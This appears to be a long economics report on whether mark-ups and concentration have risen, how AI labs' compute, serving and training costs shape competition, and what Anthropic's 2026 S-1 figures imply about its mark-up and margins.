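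Fernald and colleagues collect several cases in which a more flexible description of technology makes the estimated rise in mark-ups shrink or disappear. Using plant data for US manufacturing from 1977 to 2012, Foster and colleagues found that the mark-up rose from 1.35 to 1.48 when they assumed that all plants in a broad industry shared one elasticity. When they allowed a separate elasticity for each narrow industry, it stayed at 1.25. Demirer (2025) found a rise from 1.30 to 1.50 between 1961 and 2018 with a standard method, but only from 1.25 to 1.30 after allowing for technology that specifically makes labour more productive. However, one of Foster and colleagues' more flexible versions produced a steeper rise.

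Economists who argue that mark-ups have risen have some evidence against the automation account. Autor and colleagues found that the link between concentration and the labour share is almost the same after they adjust for how much capital each industry used at the start of each period, but that adjustment would miss automation that large firms carried out later. Barkai found that capital's share of US income fell along with labour's, once he counted only the return that capital's owners require. If machines had simply replaced workers, capital's share should have risen. But unrecorded capital, such as software and brands, would again show up as profit. De Loecker and Eeckhout, in *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, report that output elasticities have not risen, but a sector's average elasticity does not show whether its largest firms use different technology from the rest.

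Calculations by Autor and colleagues leave it uncertain how much of the fall in manufacturing's labour share came from rising mark-ups. The share fell by about 40% of its original level. By a simple accounting method, mark-ups rose by 17%, enough to explain two-fifths of the fall. By one of their statistical methods, mark-ups rose by 50%, more than enough to explain all of it.

The 61% figure is probably too high for the economy as a whole. Mark-ups accumulate along a supply chain because each firm adds its own to its suppliers' prices. Fernald and colleagues calculate that if purchases from other firms make up half of revenue, a 60% mark-up at every stage amounts to a 300% mark-up on value added. Basu (2019) points out that such a high figure would imply that technology had been getting worse. An older method, which compares the growth of inputs and output in whole industries, usually gives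 mark-ups of 3% to 6%.

### Efficient scale or barriers to entry

Large firms may have gained sales because they are better or because something keeps rivals out. Gutiérrez and Philippon favour the second explanation. They argue that weaker competition within the United States, partly due to weaker antitrust enforcement, raised concentration and led firms to invest less.

Autor and colleagues object that concentration also rose in Europe, where the authorities have been tougher on large firms. Gutiérrez, Philippon and Döttling had found that it fell there. OECD researchers traced the disagreement to a commercial database that covers only some firms. The OECD researchers' own figures come from nearly complete official records, so Autor and colleagues have the better data on this point.

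Autor and colleagues also found that productivity and patenting grew faster in industries that were becoming more concentrated, which would be surprising if protection were the main cause. But the relationship is weak. In manufacturing, the correlation between growth in concentration and growth in productivity is only about 0.06 when productivity is measured against all the main inputs, and about 0.13 when it is measured as value added per worker. Most of the differences in concentration between industries must therefore have other causes, and Autor and colleagues accept that weak competition may matter in some industries, such as healthcare.

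A slower spread of knowledge could also favour leading firms. Autor and colleagues used patent citations to measure how quickly other inventors pick up new ideas. Where the share of citations arriving within five years was 10 percentage points lower, concentration rose by an extra 3.3 points. A firm that leads because others cannot copy it may be both very efficient and well protected, so the two explanations are not always easy to separate.

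### Do the same firms stay on top?

Membership of the 500 largest listed US companies has become more stable. Autor and colleagues found that 66% of the companies in this group in 2000 had also been in it five years earlier, compared with 82% of those in the group in 2015. The proportion that had been in it ten years earlier rose from 55% in 2005 to 68% in 2015.

This is evidence that large companies stay large, but a company can remain in the top 500 after losing both the lead in its industry and its high mark-up. De Loecker and colleagues rank firms afresh each year, so the firms at the 90th percentile in 2016, where the mark-up was 2.5, need not be the ones that were there in 2010. Kehrig and Vincent studied US manufacturers and, like Autor and colleagues, found that reallocation explains most of the fall in the aggregate labour share. That result can hold even if the firms with low labour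 shares change from year to year.

### Firms that use AI

The data so far end in 2018 or earlier, when few firms used AI. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a draft working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models how competition changes as more firms adopt it. Using AI has a fixed cost in this model, as using robots did in the earlier model by Firooz, Liu and Wang, so at first only the most productive firms find it worthwhile.

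When AI becomes cheaper, the large firms that already use it cut their costs further and gain customers, while some smaller firms adopt it and win customers back. The first effect is stronger while AI is expensive and few firms can afford it, so concentration rises at first and then falls as more firms adopt. The market share of the largest 10% of firms peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. A lower fixed cost of adoption has a similar effect, because the first new adopters are also among the largest firms. Concentration still rises and then falls when firms can improve AI with their own data, although this might be expected to favour large firms.

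Whether mark-ups follow the same path depends on why adoption spreads. If AI itself gets cheaper, existing users' costs keep falling and the average mark-up keeps rising, even after concentration has started to fall. If the fixed cost falls instead, the average mark-up rises and then falls.

Firooz and colleagues took some of the model's numbers from earlier research, assumed others, and chose the rest so that the model would match US data.

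| | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% | 15.2% |
| Share of employment in those firms | 32% | 33.8% |
| AI-related share of job adverts | 2.56% | 2.56% |
| Pay of skilled workers relative to unskilled | 1.65 | 1.61 |
| Growth in AI jobs relative to the fall in the price of AI chips | 0.125 | 0.128 |

They conclude that concentration is likely to fall from here, because 18% is beyond the peak. But it is only slightly beyond, since the model's own adoption rate of 15.2% is almost exactly at the peak. If the true peak were at 25%, concentration would still be rising.

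The adoption rate is also uncertain. The 18% comes from a Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026. Together with the employment figure, it implies that firms using AI had about twice as many employees on average as those that did not. In the European Union, about 20% of firms used AI in 2025. But in a survey of senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted at about the same time as the Census Bureau's, some 70% said their firms actively used AI. They also reported that AI had not yet meaningfully changed productivity or employment. In the model, adopting AI makes a firm more productive, so many of the firms in this 70% may not count as adopters.

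Firooz and colleagues also compared changes in concentration with the growth of AI-related job adverts in almost 90 industries, using sales data for listed companies. Between 2010 and 2018, when an industry's AI share of adverts grew by one standard deviation more than another's, its top firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference was 0.1 points, with a margin of error small enough to rule out anything close to 8. This fits a rise that has levelled off, but under the model, only a negative relationship would confirm that concentration is falling. Job adverts may also have become a worse measure of adoption, since a company can subscribe to a coding assistant without hiring an AI specialist.

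For mark-ups, by contrast, growth in AI adverts one standard deviation higher was associated with mark-up growth about 5% higher in the first period and 4% higher in the second. Firooz and colleagues calculated these mark-ups from cost of goods sold, so Traina's objection applies to them too. If a company replaces call-centre staff with software that its own engineers maintain, it may move spending from cost of goods sold to overhead, which would raise its measured mark-up even if it had no more power over its customers.

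In the model, Firooz and colleagues assume that AI producers charge a mark-up of 1.5 and that new producers enter until their profits only just cover the cost of entry. The model's AI producers therefore have a high mark-up and no economic profit, like the translation firm in its smaller year. Because this result is assumed, the model is not evidence about the profits of AI labs.

### What carries over to AI labs

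Comparisons between large and small firms in the same industry are the most reliable part of the benchmark. Autor and colleagues found that firms with larger market shares had lower labour shares in all six sectors, and the difference was statistically significant in five. In manufacturing, larger firms also had higher mark-ups by every method they tried. Similar comparisons between labs would avoid some of the problems with estimating mark-ups. Suppose one lab spends 40% of its revenue on serving its models and another spends 60%. If they use similar technology, the first lab's mark-up is 1.5 times the second's, whatever the output elasticity is. The labs would still have to agree on which costs count as serving costs.

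A mark-up of 1.61 should not be the standard a lab has to beat, because it depends too much on how overhead is treated, and a business with high fixed costs can exceed it without making any economic profit. The benchmark is also a poor guide to how quickly AI labs' positions can change. In the average industry, the top four firms took five years to increase their share of sales by one or two percentage points, while sixteen labs overtook the original GPT-4 in far less time.

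Evidence from other industries also can't establish why AI might become concentrated or how long labs could keep unusually high mark-ups. It leans towards efficiency rather than protection from competition as the reason for concentration, but not strongly enough to assume the same of a new industry. Large companies tend to last, but that is weak evidence of how long any of them kept an unusually high mark-up.

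AI labs also differ from most leading firms in that they are trying to sell one general model to every industry. Most leading firms grew by concentrating on their main business. In 1982, the largest firm in a US industry operated in 13 other industries on average. By 2012, it operated in fewer than nine. Companies such as Amazon, which became dominant in several industries at once, were exceptions.

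## Comparing cost structures: scale in compute and data at AI labs

A lab that sells one general model to every industry can spread the cost of training over many customers (economies of scale) and many uses (economies of scope). Korinek and Vipra therefore expect pressure towards concentration. As training gets more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer labs. In the extreme case, the market becomes a natural monopoly, where one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than two could.

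The precedent is the online platforms of the early 2000s. Many firms entered and lost money for years, each hoping to be the survivor, until most failed and the one or few left could charge monopoly prices. Four forces helped the survivors: economies of scale and scope, network effects, data that improved the service as more people used it, and users' reluctance to switch. AI models share most of these, but their network effects are much weaker, because a ChatGPT user gains little when a neighbour joins.

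Korinek and Vipra also explain why the market was still contestable in late 2024. The leading models were close substitutes. On a popular ranking site, the top model had only about a 55% chance of beating the runner-up on a given request. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, so a newcomer willing to spend enough could catch up. Meta gave its models away. The market may also grow as fast as the cost of training, in which case it can support as many labs as before. Korinek and Vipra do not predict which will grow faster.

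Economies of scope protect leading labs less than they seem to, because they also help challengers. A lab that dominates coding can face competition from any other lab with a good general model. Adapting a model to a particular business also takes data about that business, and hospitals and manufacturers usually own their data.

### Compute is the largest fixed cost

The fixed cost in the labour-share formula is overhead labour, whereas in a lab it is mostly compute. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, broke down the spending of Anthropic and two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of its projections in December 2025 and do not separate staff from other costs. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

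| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | – | 86 | 48 |
| Research and training compute per dollar of revenue | $0.91 | $2.68 | $6.78 |

Anthropic had the most revenue and spent the least on training per dollar of sales (last row), which looks like economies of scale. But its monthly bill for research and training compute was about 22 times MiniMax's and 11 times Z.ai's, so it was not spreading the same fixed cost over more customers. The formula gives every firm the same overhead, whereas labs choose how much to spend on training, and the leaders choose to spend far more.

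Staff are still a large expense. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that chips and staff were the two largest costs of developing GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

Labs' compute suppliers also have far more bargaining power than the engineers and managers who provide overhead labour elsewhere. According to the OECD, three companies had 74% of the global cloud market in 2023, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for the processors that labs use. When a lab grows, these suppliers can raise their prices and keep some of the benefit of scale.

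Long contracts can protect labs but make them less flexible. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic will still have to pay much of that if customers leave.

### Serving customers is not free

De Ridder's superstar firms use software, which costs almost nothing to apply to one more unit of output, whereas an AI lab needs chips and electricity for every token. In the table, serving took well over half of revenue at Anthropic and MiniMax. This limits the advantage of size, because only what remains of extra sales after serving costs can help pay for training. If serving takes 60% of revenue, another $100 of sales leaves $40, compared with $95 at a software company where serving takes 5%.

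A growing lab's marginal cost can rise for a while if it uses up the compute it ordered in advance and has to rent more at short notice. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors, as Rijo reports, that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. A lab can instead move chips from training to serving customers, but it then gives up research to serve each extra customer. The line between fixed and marginal cost is therefore less clear in a lab than in the translation firm.

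### The fixed cost keeps coming back

The OECD finds that models offering the best quality available at their price hold that position for only a few months. They can still earn money after that, but usually at a lower price.

The translation firm's $2 million of software and equipment lost only 5% of its value each year. If it had lost half each year, the firm's economic profit of $600,000 in its larger year would have become a loss of $300,000, even with the same mark-up.

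The replacement model also tends to cost more than the one before. Estimates of the growth in training costs range from about 2 to 3.5 times a year:

- Cottier and colleagues estimated 2.4 times a year since 2016 for the models that use the most compute.
- Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts it at 3.5 times. The compute used to train leading language models has grown 5 times a year, and better chips offset part of the cost, since a dollar buys 49% more performance each year.
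- Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the most expensive training run to date, which cost about ten times as much in July 2026 as GPT-4 did in 2023. That is about 2 times a year.

These estimates cover different periods and models, so they can all be roughly right. They also understate what a lab spends. In Poleg's chart, the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025. Korinek and Vipra point out that such estimates usually count only the final training run, not the trial runs before it.

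### Two labs in a training race

In a hypothetical market, two labs each spend 10 on training in the first year, and serving costs each of them 30% of revenue. The large lab has revenue of 20 and the small one has revenue of 5. In the second year, both labs' revenue doubles, but the cost of the training needed to keep up triples.

| | Large lab, year 1 | Small lab, year 1 | Large lab, year 2 | Small lab, year 2 |
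|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 20 | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| Serving | 6 | 1.5 | 12 | 3 |
| Training | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Result | +4 | −6.5 | −2 | −23 |

The first year fits the superstar account. Both labs have the same gross margin and pay the same for training, and the large one makes money only because it has more customers. In the second year, the large lab's lead over the small one doubles from 10.5 to 21, but the large lab makes a loss, so a lab's advantage over its rivals can grow while its profit shrinks.

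If serving takes 30% of revenue, a lab breaks even when training takes the other 70%. The large lab's training costs rose from 50% to 75% of revenue, so it now loses money. If the small lab closes and all its customers move to the large one, the large lab's revenue rises to 50 and it makes a profit of 5. That is a margin of 10%, half its first-year margin.

The outcome depends on whether sales grow faster than spending on compute. Anthropic's recent record is mixed. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company's revenue per dollar of compute, for training and serving together, rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its revenue of $17 billion implies a ratio of about $1.70. Expensive short-term compute explains some of the drop.

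### Why rivals bid up the cost of training

If both labs in the example had kept spending 10 on training and their sales had still doubled, the large one would have made 18 in the second year. It spends 30 because it would lose customers if only its rival spent that much. The economist John Sutton described this kind of race in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991).

A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot get back if it leaves the market. Sometimes technology fixes the amount, as with the cost of the smallest efficient salt refinery. Sutton calls this an exogenous sunk cost, and in such industries a larger market has room for more firms. An endogenous sunk cost is one that firms choose to incur to win customers, such as advertising or research. Winning customers is worth more in a larger market, so firms spend more and newcomers must match their spending. Sutton studied 20 food and drink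 industries in six countries and found that those with heavy advertising remained concentrated even in large markets.

In a Cournot model, suppose customers spend a fixed total of S, split equally among n identical labs, and each lab pays F for training, including the normal return. Because total spending is fixed, a 1% higher price reduces the quantity sold by about 1%. Each lab then charges n ÷ (n − 1) times the cost of serving one more unit. It has sales of S/n and keeps 1/n of that after serving costs, leaving S/n² to pay for training. Labs enter as long as this covers F, so the number of labs is roughly the square root of S/F.

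| | Original market | Larger market, same training cost | Training cost grows in step | Training cost grows faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' spending (S) | 100 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Training cost per lab (F) | 4 | 4 | 16 | 36 |
| Number of labs | 5 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Mark-up | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Economic profit per lab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.4 |

In the last column, the market is more concentrated and the mark-up over marginal cost has doubled from 25% to 50%, as the superstar account predicts. But each lab spends 36 of its 44.4 margin on training. It keeps the remaining 8.4 only because a fourth lab would earn a margin of 25, which would not cover its training costs. This is close to the market Amodei described to Patel.

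The race continues only while customers will pay for a better model. If a cheap model is good enough for most work, as in Garicano and Saa-Requejo's tax authority example, outspending a rival wins few customers and training budgets should level off. So far they have not. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and reports that OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion in 2026.

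However, more compute does not guarantee more customers. Epoch AI judged that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025, yet Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026.

The supply of chips also limits how fast training runs can grow. The compute used in a leading training run grows fivefold each year, while the total computing power of AI chips sold grows only 2.5-fold. At those rates, the share of new chips that one training run needs would double every year. The industry could build chips faster, but Epoch AI notes that investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Amodei is therefore right that training budgets cannot keep multiplying as they have. Under Sutton's argument, though, they would settle at a large share of the market's revenue, and labs would have to keep spending that share on each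 new generation of models.

### Do users' data improve the model?

If each conversation makes a model better, the lab with the most users will improve fastest and attract still more users. Korinek and Vipra accept that this happens, but say that user data are not the main source of improvement. They also cite theoretical work by Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favour the lab that is behind if extra data soon become less useful. For example, if quality rises by one point each time a lab doubles its data, a lab with a million conversations needs another million to gain a point, while a lab with 100 million needs another 100 million.

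Public evidence about language models is thin. In an early experiment, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI took requests that customers had typed and paid people to write and rank answers to them. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the results gave answers that people preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Data about real use were therefore very valuable, but the experiment needed only tens of thousands of requests, which a lab with a modest number of customers could collect.

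Search engines have a longer record, but findings conflict on how much more data improves them. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker (2017) found little sign that results got worse when search engines kept users' records for a shorter time. Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi found in Yahoo's search records that results for a phrase improved as more people searched for it, and improved faster when Yahoo knew more about each user. The benefit may therefore be greatest for rare requests, where even a large company has few examples.

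Coding is probably where labs have the best chance of gaining an advantage from user data, because a programmer's response shows fairly clearly whether a suggestion was useful. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in 2025 that it had trained its autocomplete model on whether users accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These are Cursor's own figures, but the feedback loop seems real. However, the advantage went to Cursor, which is a lab's customer. A lab gets this kind of data only from its own products or from customers who agree to share it.

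Labs can also generate training data with their own models. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that such synthetic data would make up about 70% of the data used to train GPT-5. Synthetic data makes a large user base less of an advantage, but labs that use it to make up for a shortage of data have to spend more on compute.

### Learning by doing

A firm learns by doing when its costs fall as its total past output grows. Labs clearly learn. Within 20 months of GPT-4's release, OpenAI had made the model more than three times faster and cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92%, according to Korinek and Vipra. Better chips and published research may explain part of that improvement, and rivals could use both.

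Learning by doing protects a leader only if the knowledge stays inside the firm. Labs have published much less about their methods since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, which helps leaders. But newcomers can hire experienced people from the leading labs if they pay enough, and xAI's quick rise suggests that experience was not a strong barrier in 2024. Learning by doing therefore probably lowers costs across the industry more than it gives any one lab an advantage.

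### AI in place of staff

Labs may also use their own models to replace overhead labour. A Chinese news item, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), reports figures from Anthropic's share-sale filing. According to the filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's estimate of Claude's part in research.

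These figures measure how much work Claude does, not how much money it saves. An engineer who produces 45 times as much code is not necessarily 45 times as useful, since much of that code may not have seemed worth writing before.

Anthropic also expects AI to speed up its research. In its amended filing, which Rijo quotes, the company warns that it may "imminently" reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Korinek and Vipra call the mechanism an intelligence feedback loop, in which the lab with the best internal model improves fastest and so builds the next model sooner. This mechanism could produce a lasting monopoly more easily than any of the others.

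Using AI to speed up AI research would widen the leading lab's lead only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals. Suppose a lab is three months behind and AI doubles the speed of research at both labs. The follower then reaches the leader's present position in six weeks, so the lead shrinks from three months to six weeks. If only the leader speeds up, the gap grows. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. If every lab has to do this to survive, it is another cost of staying competitive and not in itself a source of profit.

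Staff numbers do not yet show AI replacing people on balance. Lorica reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to over $6.6 million in a year. Revenue grew even faster, so headcount must have risen. Epoch AI puts revenue per employee at about $14 million, but it had to extrapolate headcount from older reports. Anthropic may well have needed more people without Claude, but revenue per employee alone cannot show how many more.

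Replacing staff with AI may also just move the cost from wages to compute. Suppose a lab with revenue of 100 spends 30 on serving, 20 on staff and 40 on research compute, which leaves a profit of 10. AI then does half of the staff's work, which saves 10 in wages. If the compute for this costs 10, profit stays at 10. If it costs only 4, profit rises to 16, until rivals make the same saving and spend it on training or lower prices.

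The possible saving from cutting staff is also small compared with the growth in compute costs. In 2025, Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute and $2.9 billion on staff and other costs. If a compute bill of that size grows fourfold in a year, it rises by about $20 billion. A lab that cut its entire staff would save at most a seventh of that increase.

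## Estimating an AI lab's mark-up from its accounts

Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 gave outsiders their first close look at the income and costs of a leading AI lab. Before a US company sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement (S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic published its S-1 in October, and a week later its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) extended the figures to the end of September. Auditors have checked the accounts for 2025 but not the quarterly results for 2026.

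### Three quarters of income and costs

*Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, gives the filing's compute and infrastructure expense as $9.86 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and $18.81 billion for the first nine months, leaving $8.95 billion for the first half. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that the expense grew by 64% from the first quarter to the second, which implies about $3.39 billion in the first quarter and $5.56 billion in the second. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a consistent second-quarter figure of $5.6 billion. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

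| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.39 | 5.56 | 9.86 |
| All other operating expenses | 3.01 | 5.02 | 7.66 |
| Operating result | −1.67 | +0.97 | −0.57 |
| Operating margin | −35% | +8% | −3% |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | 72 cents | 48 cents | 58 cents |

In the second quarter, revenue grew more than twice as fast as the compute bill. In the third, the compute bill grew by 77% and revenue by 47%. Lower prices explain little of the change. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, and without them compute would still have cost 56 cents per dollar of revenue.

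### Why revenue per dollar of compute is not a mark-up

Anthropic divides its revenue by this expense and calls the result "compute efficiency", which was 1.72 in the third quarter. A mark-up equals revenue divided by variable cost if every unit costs the same to produce. Anthropic's ratio differs from a mark-up because the expense also covers training and research, which cost the same whether or not a customer sends one more request. For the same reason, Sacra warns that the ratio does not establish a gross margin.

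The mark-up therefore depends on how much of the compute went to serving. The next table shows the third quarter under four assumptions, with amounts in billions of dollars.

| Share of compute used for serving | Cost of serving | Mark-up | Gross margin | Left for all other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.86 | 1.7 | 42% | 7.1 |
| 75% | 7.40 | 2.3 | 56% | 9.6 |
| 50% | 4.93 | 3.4 | 71% | 12.0 |
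| 40% | 3.95 | 4.3 | 77% | 13.0 |

The first row is impossible, since Anthropic certainly trained models during the quarter, but it gives a lower limit. There is no obvious upper limit. The 40% in the last row is the serving share in Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending. It may be out of date, because the company had far more customers to serve by the summer of 2026.

The same breakdown suggests that serving has become cheaper relative to sales. Serving was projected to take 60 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, all compute took 58 cents, so serving must have taken less than that. The actual 2025 figure would have to be well below 60 cents to reverse the conclusion.

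Even a mark-up of 3.4 would not mean that Anthropic made an economic profit. Syverson's formula expresses the mark-up as revenue over total cost, multiplied by average cost over marginal cost. In the third quarter, revenue was 0.97 of operating expenses, before counting any return to investors. If half of the compute went to serving, average cost was about 3.6 times marginal cost, and the whole mark-up went towards training, staff and other overhead without fully covering it. If all of the compute went to serving, average cost was 1.8 times marginal cost, and the mark-up again did not cover the overhead. The translation firm's mark-up also fell short of its overhead in its smaller year.

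### Costs and assumptions behind the estimate

More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. Each marketplace keeps part of what the customer pays. That share is a marginal cost, because it rises with every sale, but it is not part of the compute expense. Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each marketplace. If the marketplaces kept a hypothetical 20% of those sales, they would have received about $1.4 billion in the third quarter. The lower limit on the mark-up would then be 1.5, and the estimate that assumes half of the compute is used for serving would be 2.7.

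Payment fees and some customer support costs also grow with sales, so counting them would lower the estimate a little further. Compute for users who pay nothing is closer to a marketing expense than to a cost of serving paying customers, so excluding it would raise the estimated mark-up on paid use.

The price is not always clear either. Customers who pay for each token they use supplied 79% of revenue in the first nine months, and subscribers supplied the other 21%. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends another message within the monthly allowance adds to Anthropic's costs but not to its revenue. The estimate is therefore an average over both kinds of sale. Anthropic may make a large margin on subscribers who rarely use the service and lose money on those who use it constantly.

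The calculation also assumes that twice as many tokens take twice as much compute. If chips work more efficiently when they handle many requests at once, an extra request costs less than the average one and the true mark-up is higher.

Estimating the mark-up from changes in revenue and compute spending between quarters is even less reliable than the first method. The change in compute spending still includes growth in training costs, and new capacity tends to arrive in large blocks. From the first quarter to the second, Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion and its compute spending by $2.2 billion, a ratio of 3.1. From the second to the third, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute spending by $4.3 billion, a ratio of 1.25. Anthropic's true mark-up is unlikely to have fallen that far in three months.

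Some suppliers are also shareholders. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic and is one of its largest sources of compute. If an investor charges less for compute because it hopes to gain from its shares, the accounts understate the cost of serving. They could also overstate it, because a lab may accept expensive compute as part of a deal that brings in capital. Strauss and O'Reilly want Anthropic to publish its contracts with these companies, along with the number of tokens it processes and the revenue and cost per token. With token counts and the serving cost, anyone could calculate the margin on a token directly.

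### The $5 billion of short-term compute

Anthropic told investors that its third-quarter loss came mainly from a $2.0 billion charge for donations and $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute, which was about half of the quarter's compute bill. In explaining the loss, the company did not say how much extra the short-term compute cost.

Suppose short-term compute costs twice as much per unit as compute under a multi-year contract. The $5.0 billion then bought capacity that would have cost $2.5 billion under a multi-year contract. All of the quarter's capacity would have cost $7.4 billion at the multi-year price and $14.7 billion at the short-term price.

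| Price of compute | Mark-up if all compute was for serving | Mark-up if half was |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Mixture actually paid | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Short-term | 1.15 | 2.3 |

If the multi-year capacity was full, Anthropic had to serve each additional customer with short-term compute, so the bottom row gives the mark-up on the last sale. In that case, the apparent lower limit of 1.7 is too high for that quarter. The top row is a better guide to the longer term if Anthropic can replace short-term compute with capacity at the multi-year price. The company says this will happen as its own dedicated infrastructure, Anthropic Direct, comes into use. But it will also lose the ability to stop buying compute at short notice.

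### When a variable cost is really fixed

Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic with an airline that leases its aircraft. Carrying one more passenger costs the airline very little if the plane has empty seats, but a lot if it has to lease another plane. Anthropic usually contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead and starts paying when the capacity arrives, whether or not customers use it. Compute for serving customers is a variable cost over a few years, because the lab can sign larger or smaller contracts, but most of it may be fixed over a few months.

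If demand falls short, the estimated mark-up can fall while the true one rises. A hypothetical lab has contracted to pay 60 for serving capacity and expects sales of 100, a mark-up of 1.67. If sales are only 70 at unchanged prices, the mark-up estimated from its accounts drops to 70 ÷ 60, or 1.17, as if the lab had lost most of its pricing power. But serving another customer on the idle chips would cost almost nothing, so the price is much further above marginal cost than before. The lab then has a strong reason to cut prices to fill the capacity, and its rivals may do the same if they also have idle chips.

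The cost of compute under new multi-year contracts is a better measure of marginal cost than the short-run cost for judging whether profits will last. A lab that keeps selling below that contract cost will eventually be unable to replace its capacity. The short-run cost matters more for predicting a price war.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. The five largest customers supplied 21% of revenue in the third quarter. If they had left and the compute bill had stayed the same, compute would have taken 74% of revenue, and the operating loss would have been about $4.1 billion instead of $0.6 billion. In practice, Anthropic could have given up some of its short-term compute, which costs more partly because it offers that flexibility.

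Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion include leases that have not yet started, so they are neither a debt nor an expense of the current year. Sacra gives the timing:

- About $70 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026.
- About $448 billion, including that first $70 billion, falls before 2031.
- Nearly all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

Tully counts seven large Anthropic infrastructure deals in the October filing, worth $630 billion in total, of which 70% is "non-cancellable". By contrast, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue by the end of September.

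At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $70 billion in compute payments due in the first 12 months. To keep compute at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need about $120 billion in revenue over that period. It would reach that if revenue grew about 25% a quarter, roughly half the third quarter's rate. This calculation is rough because some of the payments may be for equipment whose cost the accounts spread over later years, and Anthropic may buy more compute than it has already ordered.

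The commitments up to the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year. At 58 cents per dollar of revenue, covering them would require annual revenue of about $180 billion. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, likewise concludes that revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He thinks Anthropic can easily pay if growth continues, but could struggle if demand for its coding tools is close to the limit.

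Customers show no sign yet of leaving in large numbers. Net revenue retention, which compares existing customers' current spending with their spending a year earlier, was about 900%. Anthropic could also survive a bad year. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and in November it announced that it was selling 956 million new shares at $83 each, or about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). This money makes bankruptcy less likely without making the compute profitable.

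### A loss of 3% or a profit of 15%

Anthropic reported an operating loss of 3% of revenue for the third quarter and an "adjusted" operating profit of 15%. The adjusted figure excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars, and the last two rows are calculated from the published margin.

| | Third quarter |
|---|---|
| Reported operating result | −0.6 |
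| Charge for matching employees' donations | 2.0 |
| Stock pay and any other excluded contributions | about 1.1 |
| Adjusted operating result | about 2.5 |

Stock pay is a real cost, because engineers accept shares in place of cash and the existing owners are left with a smaller part of the company. Leaving it out makes a lab look more profitable than an identical one that pays its staff in cash. The case for leaving out the donations, which Anthropic made by giving company shares to match its employees' gifts, is stronger. They do not help to build or serve models, although a generous matching scheme may help to attract staff. Leaving out only the $2.0 billion for donations gives an operating margin of about 8%, which probably describes the business most fairly of the three figures.

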